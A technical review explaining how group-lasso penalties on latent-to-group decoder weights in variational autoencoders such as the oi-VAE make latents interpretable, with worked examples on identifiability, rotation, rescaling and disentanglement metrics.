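# Group-sparsity penalties on latent-to-group weights as a way to interpretable, disentangled representations

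## Latent dimensions, groups and disentanglement

A latent variable model explains many measured variables with a few unmeasured ones. A motion-capture recording of someone walking might contain sixty joint angles per frame, but the angles change together, and a few numbers (where the person is in the stride, how fast they go, how far the arms swing) would account for most of the movement. In a model, each of these numbers is called a latent dimension, or latent. In a deep model, a neural network turns the latents into the measured variables, which makes it hard to say what any one latent does.

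Group-sparsity penalties are meant to make latents easier to interpret. They suit data whose variables fall into named groups, such as the angles of one joint, the signals from one brain region, or the activations of one language model. During training, the penalty pushes each latent to influence only a few groups, so that a reader can name the latent after the groups it affects. People who use these penalties often also hope that each latent will capture one real factor of variation in the data, but that requires separate evidence.

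### The variational autoencoder

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the model that much of this work starts from, the variational autoencoder (VAE). Take one frame x of the walking data and a model with eight latents. The encoder, a neural network, takes in the sixty angles and returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent. The model then draws a value for each latent from the corresponding bell curve. The eight values together are the latent code z. The decoder, a second network, takes z and returns a probability distribution over the sixty angles, for instance a Gaussian centred on its best guess. Training adjusts both networks to make the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over all frames:

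E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first part is the reconstruction term, the log probability that the decoder gives to the original frame. It is higher when the reconstruction is closer to that frame. The second part is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution q(z | x) is from a fixed prior p(z), an independent standard normal for every latent.

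For Gaussians, each latent adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²) to the KL term. A latent with μ = 0 and σ = 1 on every frame adds zero, but it carries no information because its value is pure noise. Encoding a frame at μ = 2 with σ = 0.1 adds about 3.8, so it reduces the total loss only if the reconstruction term improves by more than that. The KL term thus limits how much information the code can hold. It also keeps the codes of all frames close to a standard normal distribution, so one can draw a new z from that distribution and decode it into a new frame.

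### Outputs in named groups

This objective does not make individual latents interpretable. In an ordinary dense decoder, every latent feeds every hidden unit and, through them, every angle. Changing the third latent may move all sixty angles, by amounts that depend on the other seven latents. One can still measure these influences by experiment. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (Lang, Rahman and Liu, 2026) varies one latent at a time, holds the rest fixed, and records how much each output feature changes, which yields a table of latents against features. With a dense decoder, though, such a table will rarely contain exact zeros, so the reader has to choose a threshold below which an influence counts as none.

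Ainsworth, Foti and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable VAEs for nonlinear group factor analysis*, changed the decoder instead. Their model, the oi-VAE, splits the outputs into named groups and gives each group g its own decoder. All the decoders share the same code z, but each first multiplies it by its own latent-to-group matrix W(g). Latent j can affect group g only through column j of that matrix, so if the column is all zeros, latent j has no influence on the group, whatever the later layers do. The group weight is the Euclidean length of the column, and a latent's support is the set of groups it can affect.

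Separate decoders produce zeros only when combined with a group lasso penalty on the columns of the latent-to-group weights. The remaining nonzero columns show which latents are linked to which groups. The groups linked to a latent suggest a name for it, and several brain regions linked to the same latent look like a system worth studying as a whole.

This only works if a group means the same thing in every example. Moran, Sridhar and colleagues make this point for single features in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding* (2021): a column of a genomics table is the same gene in every sample, whereas pixel 400 of a photograph may show an ear in one picture and sky in the next.

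### The linear ancestors

The idea is older than deep learning. Factor analysis, a standard statistical method, models an observation y as Λx + ε, where x is a small set of factors, ε is noise and the loading matrix Λ contains the weight of each factor on each variable. In *Bayesian group factor analysis with structured sparsity*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2014) describe how sparsity was added to this model. Sparse factor analysis sets many individual loadings to zero or close to it. In gene-expression data, a factor with few non-zero loadings can then be interpreted as a cluster of genes under common control.

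Group factor analysis applies sparsity to whole groups of variables instead of single variables. In *Bayesian Group Factor Analysis*, Virtanen, Klami and colleagues (2011) assumed that factors are active in only some groups, which separates variation shared between groups from variation specific to one. Their prior can shrink a factor's loadings on a group as one block. According to Zhao and colleagues, Jia and colleagues had achieved a similar result a year earlier with an explicit penalty that sums the lengths of those blocks. This is the linear form of the oi-VAE's penalty, and the oi-VAE reduces to group-sparse linear factor analysis if every decoder outputs its input unchanged.

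Zhao and colleagues added zeros inside the blocks as well. They also allowed dense factors, which affect nearly every variable, because much of the variation in gene-expression data comes from sources that affect many genes at once, such as laboratory batches or sex. A model with only sparse factors represents such variation poorly. The same concern applies to every deep model that penalises each latent for each group it affects.

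### Sparse code, sparse mapping, disentanglement

This literature uses similar names for three different properties. A sparse code has few active latents on any one example, though the active latents may differ between examples. In a sparse mapping, the weights let each latent influence only a few groups, which are the same on every example. In a disentangled representation, each latent corresponds to only one true factor of variation in the world.

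Ainsworth and colleagues expressly do not aim for a sparse code, which in their view explains nothing about how the data arise. They add that compressing the code too much could even make a model harder to interpret. In *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2019) point out that many authors use "disentanglement" to mean only that the latents are statistically independent, while others mean, more ambitiously, that the latents capture the true factors. The second sense is the one that matters for interpretation, and a model can have a sparse mapping without capturing the true factors.

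Take a figure with four joints, each with several angles: shoulder, elbow, hip and knee. Suppose four independent, normally distributed factors drive it. Two of them, reaching (a₁) and waving (a₂), both move the shoulder and the elbow. Two others, b₁ and b₂, both move the hip and the knee. Now suppose a trained model has these latents:

z₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2, z₂ = (a₁ − a₂)/√2, z₃ = (b₁ + b₂)/√2, z₄ = (b₁ − b₂)/√2

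Each latent influences two of the four groups, as each true factor does, and the latents are independent standard normals. Someone reading the weights would correctly label z₁ and z₂ as "arm" latents and z₃ and z₄ as "leg" latents, but no latent matches a true factor. For example, increasing z₁ makes the figure reach and wave at the same time.

Ainsworth and colleagues argue that penalising the links between latents and groups leads the model to learn latents with little correlation, each capturing a distinct mode of variation. In the example, the latents have few links and zero correlation but still mix the factors. Conversely, a latent that captures a single factor can have many links. Walking speed affects every joint, so a latent that matched it perfectly would be linked to every group.

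### Why the data alone cannot decide

More data would not correct the model in the figure. Its decoder can undo the mixing in the first step, so the model assigns every frame the same probability as a model with the true factors would. Factor analysts have long known the linear version of this problem, in which rotating the factors and loadings together leaves the fit unchanged. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) give the same argument for VAEs with a standard normal prior in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*. Putting more weight on the KL term, as the popular β-VAE does to encourage disentanglement, does not help by itself, since Mathieu and colleagues show that its objective also does not change under rotation with that prior.

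Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the problem goes beyond rotations and Gaussians. For any two or more independent factors z that have a probability density, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, while every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. A decoder that first inverts f generates exactly the same data from f(z) as the original decoder does from z. A learner that sees only the data cannot tell z from f(z), so whatever latents it learns are entangled with respect to at least one of them. In statistical terms, the latents are not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine them up to reordering and a separate relabelling of each one's values.

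The theorem covers arbitrary models, and real data may have structure that a method can exploit. But Locatello and colleagues stress that this requires assumptions about both the model and the data. The model must be built to select particular solutions, and the data must be such that those solutions are the true ones. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image data sets. Random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without access to the true factors. All six methods act on the distribution of the code, and none penalises the mapping from latents to outputs, so these experiments don't test whether a sparse mapping helps.

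A sparse mapping could be the missing assumption because most ways of mixing latents make the mapping less sparse. In a variant of the example where a₁ moves only the shoulder and a₂ only the elbow, the true factors need two links between latents and groups. The mixtures (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and (a₁ − a₂)/√2 each move both joints, so together they need four. A preference for fewer links therefore rules out the mixtures, which is how Zhao and colleagues deal with rotation in the linear case. In the original example, both solutions used the same number of links, so counting links could not distinguish them. The sparsity assumption therefore helps mainly when the factors affect different sets of groups.

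Moran and colleagues proved this for a class of deep models. Their central assumption is that every factor has at least two "anchor" features that depend on it alone, which may not hold for a given dataset. Khemakhem and colleagues instead obtain identifiability from an extra observed variable, such as a class label or a time index, that shifts the distribution of the latents.

### How the studies score a model

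The usual measure of fit is held-out likelihood, the probability a trained model assigns to data it has not seen. Computing it exactly requires averaging over all possible codes, which is infeasible for a deep decoder, so researchers tend to report an estimate or the VAE's training objective, which is a lower bound on the exact value. A good score shows that the model predicts well, but not whether it is disentangled, because the mixed model in the figure and the true one have the same likelihood.

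Scoring disentanglement requires knowing the true factors, which in practice means using synthetic data. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, train a regression to predict each true factor from the latents and record how important each latent is to each prediction. They convert the importances for latent i into shares Pᵢⱼ that sum to one over the K factors. The latent's score is one minus the entropy of its shares, with logarithms to base K. This score is 1 if the latent matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall DCI disentanglement score averages the latents' scores, giving more weight to latents that matter more. C and I stand for two companion scores, completeness (whether a single latent captures each factor) and informativeness (how well the latents predict the factors).

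The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is a more direct measure. To compute it, Khemakhem and colleagues correlate every latent with every true factor, find the one-to-one matching that makes the correlations as large as possible, and average the matched correlations, ignoring signs. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses MCC to measure the recovery of single factors.

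With importances taken from linear regression, the mixed model of the four-jointed figure has a DCI disentanglement of 0.5 and an MCC of 0.71. Every latent in it is an even blend of two factors, so an MCC around 0.7 is much worse than it looks. DCI values are also hard to compare between papers because they depend on the regression method. Eastwood and Williams scored the same VAE at 0.67 with a sparse linear regression and at 0.86 with random forests. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) found in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, a longer version of their study, that different scores do not always agree on which models count as disentangled.

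Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested when the scores mislead, using artificial codes of known quality. When the true factors were strongly correlated, MCC reached as much as 0.97 for a code that mixed them. It stayed at 1.0 when the code dropped all the factors but one, because MCC only counts matched pairs. With two samples per latent, pure noise scored 0.83. DCI disentanglement can mislead when a model has spare latents. For one kind of mixed code, it rose from about 0.42 to about 0.80 as the number of latents grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors. Joshi and colleagues advise authors to report a random code's score alongside their own result.

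Real recordings of bodies, brains and cells don't come with known true factors, so neither score can be used in its normal form. One substitute, used in *ICE-BeeM* (2020), is to compute the MCC between two training runs of the same model. A high value means the latents depend little on the random starting point, but even if the runs agree perfectly, both may have learned the same mixture of the true factors.

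## How the penalty works

The oi-VAE's training objective is the VAE's objective minus a penalty on the latent-to-group weights:

λ Σ_g Σ_j ‖W(g)_j‖

Here W(g)_j is column j of group g's latent-to-group matrix, ‖·‖ is Euclidean length, and λ > 0 sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is pairwise because the sum contains one length for each pair of latent and group. With eight latents and twenty joints, the sum has 160 terms. A latent that influences three joints contributes three nonzero terms, and its other columns are zero and add nothing.

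### A lasso for blocks of weights

The penalty comes from regression. The lasso, a standard regression method, penalises the absolute value of every coefficient and sets many of them to zero, which leaves a short list of predictors. It works less well when several coefficients belong to one variable. For instance, if a regression codes blood type as three yes-or-no columns, the lasso may keep one and drop the other two. Its choice also depends on how the variable is coded, as Yuan and Lin (2006) point out in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*. They use the group lasso, which penalises the Euclidean length of each variable's coefficients, a form they credit to Bakin (1999). All of a variable's coefficients then stay or drop out together.

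In the oi-VAE, each column of W(g) is a block with p entries, where p is the number of values that the matrix passes to group g's decoder. Yuan and Lin also multiplied each length by the square root of the block's size, but all the blocks here have p entries, so that would only change the scale of λ.

Rotating those p values changes the entries of W(g) but not the length of any column, and the next layer can undo the rotation. The penalty therefore does not depend on this arbitrary choice of coordinates. It is also the same for a concentrated column such as (0.5, 0) and a diffuse one such as (0.3, 0.4), because both have length 0.5. Mixing the latents, by contrast, combines whole columns and usually changes their lengths.

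### Why some columns become exactly zero

The more common penalty in deep learning, the sum of squared weights, has a slope that shrinks with the weight, so it makes unneeded weights small without bringing them to zero. The group-sparsity penalty uses the length of each column, which has slope 1 however short the column is, so it pushes short columns towards zero as strongly as long ones. At zero the length has no single slope, which ordinary gradient descent handles badly.

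The column (0.03, 0.04) has length 0.05. If the learning rate η is set so that ηλ = 0.1, and the data loss has zero gradient with respect to this column, a gradient step on the penalty moves the column 0.1 towards the origin and overshoots to (−0.03, −0.04). The next step moves it back. Kolb, Frost and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating*, note that early work on neural networks optimised the group lasso with plain gradient descent, failed to get sparse solutions, and had to prune weights afterwards.

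Ainsworth and colleagues use proximal gradient descent, which splits each update in two. An ordinary gradient step on everything except the penalty takes the column to some point v. The proximal step then replaces v with the vector w that minimises

½‖w − v‖² + ηλ‖w‖

The left-hand term keeps w close to v, and the right-hand term makes it short. Among all vectors of a given length, the closest to v is the one that points in the same direction, so only the length t of w remains to be chosen. That leaves a problem in one variable: minimise ½(t − ‖v‖)² + ηλt over t ≥ 0. The derivative is t − ‖v‖ + ηλ, which is zero at t = ‖v‖ − ηλ. If this value is negative, the best allowed length is t = 0. The result is

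w = max(0, 1 − ηλ/‖v‖) · v

*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) calls this step block soft-thresholding. With ηλ = 0.1, the column (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, so the step multiplies it by 0.8 and returns (0.24, 0.32). The column (0.03, 0.04) has length 0.05, which is less than 0.1, so the step returns (0, 0). *Non-linear, Sparse Dimensionality Reduction via Path Lasso Penalized Autoencoders* (2021) points out that all members of a block reach zero at the same time.

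A column that has reached zero can become nonzero again. The gradient step moves a zero column by η times the length of the gradient, and the proximal step returns it to zero unless the gradient is longer than λ. So at the end of training, a latent has no link to a group if lengthening its column from zero would improve the rest of the objective by less than λ per unit of length. Yuan and Lin derive the same condition for regression. In a deep decoder it is only a local test, because the gradient depends on the current values of the other latents and the later layers' weights, so two training runs may well end with different columns at zero.

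Surviving columns are shorter than they would be without the penalty, an effect called shrinkage, because each one stops growing when further length would improve the fit by exactly λ per unit. In the simplest regression setting, with uncorrelated, standardised predictors and no weighting by block size, the group lasso shortens every surviving block by the same amount. With λ = 0.1, a block of length 5 loses a fiftieth of its length and a block of length 0.5 loses a fifth, so weak but real effects shrink the most in proportion to their size.

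The oi-VAE applies proximal steps only to the latent-to-group matrices and trains everything else with the Adam optimiser. A penalised block can also include encoder weights. *Disentangled VAE Representations for Multi-Aspect and Missing Data* (Ainsworth, Foti and Fox, 2018) gives each group its own encoder, stacks the encoder weights that connect group g to latent j onto the matching decoder column, and penalises the length of the whole stack. When a stack is set to zero, the latent no longer influences the group and the group no longer provides information about the latent.

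### The penalty as a prior

Ainsworth and colleagues arrive at the penalty through a prior distribution on the weights, which they take from Kyung, Gill and colleagues (2010), in *Penalized Regression, Standard Errors, and Bayesian Lassos*. For each pair of latent and group, the prior draws a variance γ² and then a column with that variance:

γ² ~ Gamma((p + 1)/2, λ²/2)

W(g)_j ~ N(0, γ²I)

The gamma distribution's two parameters are its shape and its rate. A larger λ makes small variances more likely, and a small variance keeps the whole column close to zero.

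The group lasso follows from averaging over γ². For a column w, the normal density contributes (γ²)^(−p/2) exp(−‖w‖²/2γ²), and the gamma density contributes (γ²)^((p−1)/2) exp(−λ²γ²/2). The gamma's shape parameter is chosen so that the powers of γ² multiply to (γ²)^(−1/2) for every p. The product then has a known integral over γ², proportional to exp(−λ‖w‖). Its negative logarithm is λ‖w‖ plus a constant, so finding the most probable weights under this prior is the same as minimising a loss with a group lasso penalty.

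Integrating out γ² before training makes exact zeros possible. If the model keeps γ², the column has a normal prior at any fixed value of γ². This prior amounts to the squared penalty ‖w‖²/2γ², which makes weights small but not exactly zero. Ainsworth and colleagues compared the version without γ² with standard variational inference, which also learns a distribution for γ², and with other schemes. The version without γ² converged faster and found sparser models.

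The prior gives an exactly zero column a probability of zero, so zeros appear only because training looks for the single most probable set of weights. Other priors, such as the one in *Bayesian Variable Selection and Estimation for Group Lasso* (2015), combine the density above with a positive probability of "no link", where the weights are exactly zero. The oi-VAE provides no such probability, so a reader of its weights cannot tell whether a zero is strongly or barely supported. Refitting the model on resampled data (the bootstrap) is not a simple remedy. For linear regression with the lasso, Kyung and colleagues prove that the bootstrap gives inconsistent standard errors for coefficients whose true value is zero.

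### When the penalty favours the true factors

For the penalty to select the true factors, mixing them must make the columns longer in total.

In a variant of the four-jointed figure, reaching moves only the shoulder and waving moves only the elbow. With one output per joint and both factors at strength 1, the two latent-to-group matrices stack into the 2 × 2 identity matrix, and the penalty is 2λ. Rotating the latents by 45 degrees gives four weights of magnitude 0.71 and raises the penalty to 2.83λ. At a general angle θ, the penalty is 2λ(|cos θ| + |sin θ|), which is lowest when each latent matches one factor. Even a one-degree rotation from that minimum raises it to 2.03λ.

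Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2022), in *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using L^p Losses and Related Inference Problems*, prove a more general version for linear factor analysis. If every measured variable depends on at most one factor, and no factor is redundant, only the true loadings minimise the sum of absolute loadings, apart from reordering and changes of sign. With one output per group and no later layers, the pairwise penalty is λ times that sum. Their method rotates the loadings after fitting the model. *Sparse estimation via nonconcave penalized likelihood in a factor analysis model* (2012) notes that, with a finite sample, unpenalised estimates cannot have this simple structure exactly, even if the true loadings do. A penalty during training can still produce exact zeros.

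When variables share factors, the guarantee no longer applies. Liu and colleagues give an example with two factors and seven variables, three of which depend on both factors. The true loadings in this example do not minimize the sum of absolute loadings. Subtracting a small multiple ε of the factor 2 loadings from the factor 1 loadings preserves the fit if the two factors may become slightly correlated. This links two more variables to factor 1, which adds 1.31ε to the sum. But it also shrinks the three shared variables' loadings on factor 1, which reduces the sum by 1.55ε, so the total falls even though there are more links.

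A penalty on lengths therefore only approximates a count of links. Summing the square roots of the loadings comes closer, because a square root rises steeply from zero, so even a weak new link adds a substantial penalty. In the seven-variable example, this criterion does find the true loadings. But it is harder to optimise, and Liu and colleagues got similar results from the two criteria in most of their simulations and real data, so they recommend starting with absolute values.

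In other cases, the penalty is the same for the true factors and for mixtures of them. Suppose that each group has two outputs and that W(1) and W(2) are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so both latents influence both groups. Rotating the latents turns each matrix into a rotation matrix, whose columns still have length 1. The two matrices have four columns in total, so the penalty is 4λ for every rotation. Latents with the same support can then mix without changing the penalty, as reaching and waving could in the original four-jointed figure. If the columns differ in length or are not perpendicular, the penalty depends on the rotation. Within any one group, however, it is lowest when the columns are perpendicular, and true factors need not have perpendicular columns.

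The penalty can also be lower for latents that are not the true factors. Let z₁ be how far a person leans forward and z₂ how far they twist their trunk. Leaning moves both shoulders forward, and twisting moves the left shoulder forward and the right one back. If each shoulder is a group, the left shoulder's position is z₁ + z₂ and the right shoulder's is z₁ − z₂. The true factors therefore need four weights of size 1, for a total penalty of 4λ. The latents could instead be (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. Like z₁ and z₂, these are independent standard normals, but each moves only one shoulder, with weight 1.41, so the total penalty is 2.83λ.

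The penalised model would therefore learn a left-shoulder latent and a right-shoulder latent. Its weights would be as easy to read as possible, but changing either latent would still lean and twist the trunk at the same time. Moran and colleagues' proof excludes this case because it assumes anchor features, which depend on only one factor each, and neither shoulder does.

### Penalising whole latents

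A group lasso can also use larger blocks. The whole-latent penalty puts all the output weights of a latent into one block:

λ Σ_j √(Σ_g ‖W(g)_j‖²)

*Group Sparse Regularization for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) puts all of a neuron's outgoing weights in one block to make networks smaller. In a latent variable model, this penalty removes entire latents, not individual links. The oi-VAE's penalty takes this form if all the outputs belong to a single group.

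The choice of penalty matters when several groups share a factor. Suppose walking speed affects two groups, each with strength a. A model can represent it with one latent linked to both groups, or with two identical copies of the latent, one for each group. The pairwise penalty is 2λa in both cases, because each solution contains two columns of length a. The whole-latent penalty is also 2λa for the copies, but it is about 1.41λa for the shared latent, which has one block of length √(a² + a²). With twenty groups, the whole-latent penalty is about 4.5λa for the shared latent and 20λa for the copies.

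| Case | Latents | Pairwise penalty | Whole-latent penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor for each group | True factors | 2λ | 2λ |
| | Rotated by 45° | 2.83λ | 2λ |
| Two factors with the same support | True factors | 4λ | 2.83λ |
| | Any rotation | 4λ | 2.83λ |
| Sum and difference | True factors | 4λ | 2.83λ |
| | One latent for each group | 2.83λ | 2.83λ |
| One shared factor of strength a | One latent | 2λa | 1.41λa |
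| | Two copies | 2λa | 2λa |

The whole-latent penalty does not help with rotation in any of these cases. It causes no error with leaning and twisting, but it does not favor the true factors when each drives its own group. It also does little to keep supports small. Extending a latent from two groups to three, at strength a, adds 0.32λa to the whole-latent penalty and λa to the pairwise one.

The weakness of the pairwise penalty is that it gives the same value to one latent linked to two groups as to two copies of that latent, each linked to one group. The copies look sparser in a table of group weights, and a reader would take them for separate causes.

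### What the KL term adds

In a VAE, the KL term breaks that tie. *Discovering Influential Factors in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) shows that each latent's average contribution to the KL term is the sum of the information the latent carries about the data and the mismatch between the overall distribution of its values and the prior. Suppose walking speed follows a standard normal distribution, and the encoder records it with noise σ = 0.1 in a latent whose values match the prior overall. This latent adds about 2.3 per frame to the KL term, and a second latent that copies it with the same precision adds another 2.3.

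Most of the KL added by the second copy comes from repetition. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) divides the KL term into the information in the code as a whole, the statistical dependence between the latents, and each latent's mismatch with the prior. In the walking-speed example, the copy adds only about 0.34 of information, since a second noisy reading of the same number is only slightly useful, and the remaining 1.96 comes from dependence. The pairwise penalty is equal for both solutions, so the KL term favours the shared latent, although training may still get stuck with the copies. In models without a KL term, the tie remains. Researchers who use crosscoders, a tool for comparing language models, call the resulting split into copies latent decoupling.

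The KL term is less useful against rotation. Mathieu and colleagues argue that rotating the latents leaves the VAE objective unchanged, but their argument requires an encoder that can rotate its noise along with the latents. The usual encoder adds independent noise to each latent, and *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) argues that this restriction breaks the symmetry. Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, works through the linear case, where independent noise is optimal only if the latents line up with the data's principal directions (perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them). If the data vary equally along two of these directions, the latents can still rotate between them.

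In all the rotation examples above, the factors have equal strength, so the VAE objective is the same for every rotation and the penalty determines the result. With unequal strengths, the two can conflict. If a person leans more than they twist, the principal directions are leaning and twisting, so the VAE objective favours the true factors while the penalty still favours a mixture. Principal directions match the true factors in this example, but they may not in others. Kalinin (2026) cautions in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* that latents aligned with principal directions have not necessarily separated the physical factors.

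The KL term also limits how much rescaling can reduce the penalty. Doubling all the latents and halving every column of W(g) halves the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Kalinin explains that in an ordinary VAE the encoder and decoder can compensate for any such rescaling, so only the KL term fixes the scale. At the optimum, every latent then has a mean square of 1.

The pairwise penalty shifts this optimum. Let m be a latent's mean square and L the total length of its columns across all groups. Multiplying the latent by s and dividing its columns by s changes the relevant part of the loss to ½ms² − log s + λL/s. If s = 1 is optimal, the slope there, m − 1 − λL, is zero, so m = 1 + λL. The penalty therefore shortens the columns and spreads the latents out beyond the prior, more so for latents with many links. Samples from the prior then cover somewhat less than the full range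 of the codes.

### Rescaling inside the decoder

Group g's decoder multiplies W(g)z by the weights V of its next layer, and nothing in the VAE objective limits the size of V. Dividing W(g) by 1,000 and multiplying V by 1,000 leaves the output unchanged but cuts the group's penalty to a thousandth of its value. Ainsworth and colleagues observe that the group lasso on its own encourages this rescaling. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) describes the same freedom for each neuron in a ReLU network. One can multiply the neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor and divide its outgoing weights by the same factor without changing the output. If the later weights are unrestricted, a model could therefore make the penalty negligible at any λ without removing any links between latents and groups.

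To prevent this, Ainsworth and colleagues place a standard normal prior on the weights of the later layers, which adds half the sum of their squares to the loss. Consider just the next layer. Let a be the total length of the columns of W(g), and b the Euclidean length of all the entries of V taken together. If the model multiplies W(g) by c and divides V by c, the two penalties add up to

λac + b²/(2c²)

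The slope with respect to c is λa − b²/c³, which is zero at c = (b²/(λa))^(1/3). At this value the left-hand term equals (λab)^(2/3) and the right-hand term is half as large, so the lowest possible cost is

1.5 (λab)^(2/3)

Rescaling leaves the product ab unchanged, so it no longer lowers the penalty. Training can lower the penalty only by weakening the combined effect of the two layers, for instance by dropping links.

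The power of 2/3 is one case of a general pattern. For a given product of two factors, the sum of their squared penalties is smallest when the factors are equal in size, according to *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026). Kolb, Frost and colleagues extend this to a block of weights written as the product of D factors. Squared penalties on all the factors then have the same minima as a penalty on the block's length to the power 2/D. With two factors, this is the ordinary group lasso, which can therefore be trained without proximal steps. In the oi-VAE, the length penalty on W(g) is equivalent to squared penalties on two factors, and V is the third, which gives the power of 2/3. Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Weight Factorization*, prove the matching result for single weights and note that powers below 1 penalise small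 weights more aggressively.

In the oi-VAE, the power applies to the total column length in a group, because all of the group's columns share the same V. Columns in a group still trade off by length, but each extra unit of length adds less to the penalty when the group's total is already large. With λb = 1 and b held fixed, the first unit adds 1.5, the second 0.88 and the eighth 0.51. A joint that several latents already move can therefore gain another link more easily than a joint moved by only one. In the rotation example, mixing two factors that each drive their own group now gives a penalty 26 per cent higher than keeping them apart, down from 41 per cent.

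The penalty on a given product ab therefore grows less than proportionally with λ. Raising λ eightfold only quadruples it. Making the weight on the squared penalty 64 times smaller has the same effect as making λ eight times smaller, so a published value of λ is hard to interpret without knowing the penalty on the later layers. The effect of λ also depends on how the fit term is scaled. Ainsworth and colleagues used λ = 1 in their experiments on joints, with the reconstruction loss divided by the size of the dataset. If they had summed the loss over all frames instead, the same λ would have been a much weaker penalty.

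Group weights are also hard to compare between models. At the best scale, the columns of W(g) have a total length of (ab)^(2/3)/λ^(1/3), so an eightfold increase in λ halves this total even if the decoder computes the same function. Column lengths can differ between groups in one model for a similar reason, since each group has its own later layers and some may amplify more than others. Comparisons between columns of the same group are safer because those columns pass through the same later layers, and rescaling doesn't change which columns are exactly zero.

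If λ is too large early in training, a group can lose all its links to the latents. V then no longer affects the fit, and its squared penalty drives it towards zero. The gradient that could restore a column of W(g) has to pass through V, so it disappears too, and the group stays disconnected even if a latent could have explained it. Increasing λ gradually reduces this risk. The final value has to be tuned on each dataset, usually by held-out likelihood.

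## The oi-VAE on body joints and brain regions

Ainsworth and colleagues introduced the oi-VAE in February 2018. The conference version, *oi-VAE* (2018), spells out the name as "output interpretable VAE". They claim that the model's pairwise penalty disentangles the latents and reveals systems of groups, such as brain regions that work together.

The oi-VAE was tested on synthetic images and on recordings of one person walking and of one person's brain. The networks were small. In the walking model, a joint's latent-to-group matrix turns the latents into eight numbers, a tanh squashes each number, and one linear layer turns the results into the joint's angles. The encoder's mean is a linear function of all the joint angles.

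### Does the penalty reduce correlation?

Ainsworth and colleagues base their case for disentanglement on the claim that the penalty leads to a representation that "minimizes correlation across the components of z". They do not derive this claim or report correlations between the latents of any trained model.

The penalty depends only on the weights, so it can affect the correlation between latents only indirectly, by changing which latents the model learns. The KL term, which an ordinary VAE also has, is the part of the objective that favours independent latents. In the same month, Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, changed the training objective to directly encourage independence between the latents.

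In linear factor analysis, a lasso penalty can miss the true structure when the factors are correlated but the model assumes they aren't. Hirose and Yamamoto (2013), in *Estimation of oblique structure via penalized likelihood factor analysis*, simulated 50 observations of six variables. One factor drives the first three variables and another drives the last three, all with loadings of 0.9, and the two factors have a correlation of 0.6. A lasso that assumed uncorrelated factors gave one factor loadings between 0.53 and 0.89 on all six variables. When Hirose and Yamamoto let the model estimate the correlation as well, its loadings came close to the true ones, and the largest loading that should have been zero was 0.09.

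Liu and colleagues note that when a model keeps its factors uncorrelated, the loading matrix can account for the dependence between factors instead, but this makes the loadings larger in total. The absolute values of the true loadings add up to 5.4, while the lowest total that fits equally well with uncorrelated factors is 6.48. The lasso penalty is therefore lower when the factors are allowed to correlate.

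The oi-VAE's prior treats the latents as independent, but during training only the KL term enforces this. In a linear VAE with one output per group, trained on the same six variables, a correlation of 0.6 between latents would add only about 0.2 per example to the loss and would reduce the penalty by 1.08λ. Correlated latents would therefore be the better solution for λ above about 0.2. So when the true factors are correlated, as the movements of two legs surely are, the penalty can increase the correlation between latents.

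### Bars in synthetic images

For a synthetic test with known factors, Ainsworth and colleagues made 2,048 images of 8 × 8 pixels. In each image, one randomly chosen row has the value 0.5, the other rows are zero, and every pixel has added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each row is a group. With eight latents and λ = 1, every latent ended up linked to exactly one row. With λ = 0, the model still had a separate decoder for each row, but its links were no longer sparse. The two versions had nearly identical training and test errors, so the one-to-one pattern came from the penalty rather than a better fit.

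This is close to the easiest case for the penalty, because each factor drives one group and no group depends on two factors. Every pixel in a row depends on that row's factor alone, so the images also meet the anchor-feature assumption of Moran and colleagues. Each latent-to-group matrix had a single output, so each of its columns had one entry and the group lasso reduced to an ordinary lasso. The decoder was also linear, so the model that succeeded here was sparse linear factor analysis trained as a VAE.

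The bars are also a small counterexample to the argument about correlation, because the true factors were the sparser solution but not the least correlated one. Since exactly one row is on in each image, any two rows have a correlation of −1/7. Seven uncorrelated latents could represent all eight patterns, because the state of the last row follows from the other seven. The penalised model used eight latents, and if each one tracks its row, they are slightly correlated.

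Ainsworth and colleagues then gave the model 16 latents, twice the number of rows. The model used only the latents it needed and had a test log-likelihood of 100.1, against 95.4 for a version without the penalty and without the prior on the decoder weights. The gap on the training images was almost the same (99.9 against 95.1), so reduced overfitting does not explain the improvement. Because the comparison removes both the penalty and the prior, it does not show how much of the gain is due to the penalty.

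Some of the pruning would probably have happened without the group-sparsity penalty. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) explains that an unneeded latent in an ordinary VAE carries only white noise, which would spoil the reconstruction, so training generally sets that latent's weights in the first decoder layer to zero.

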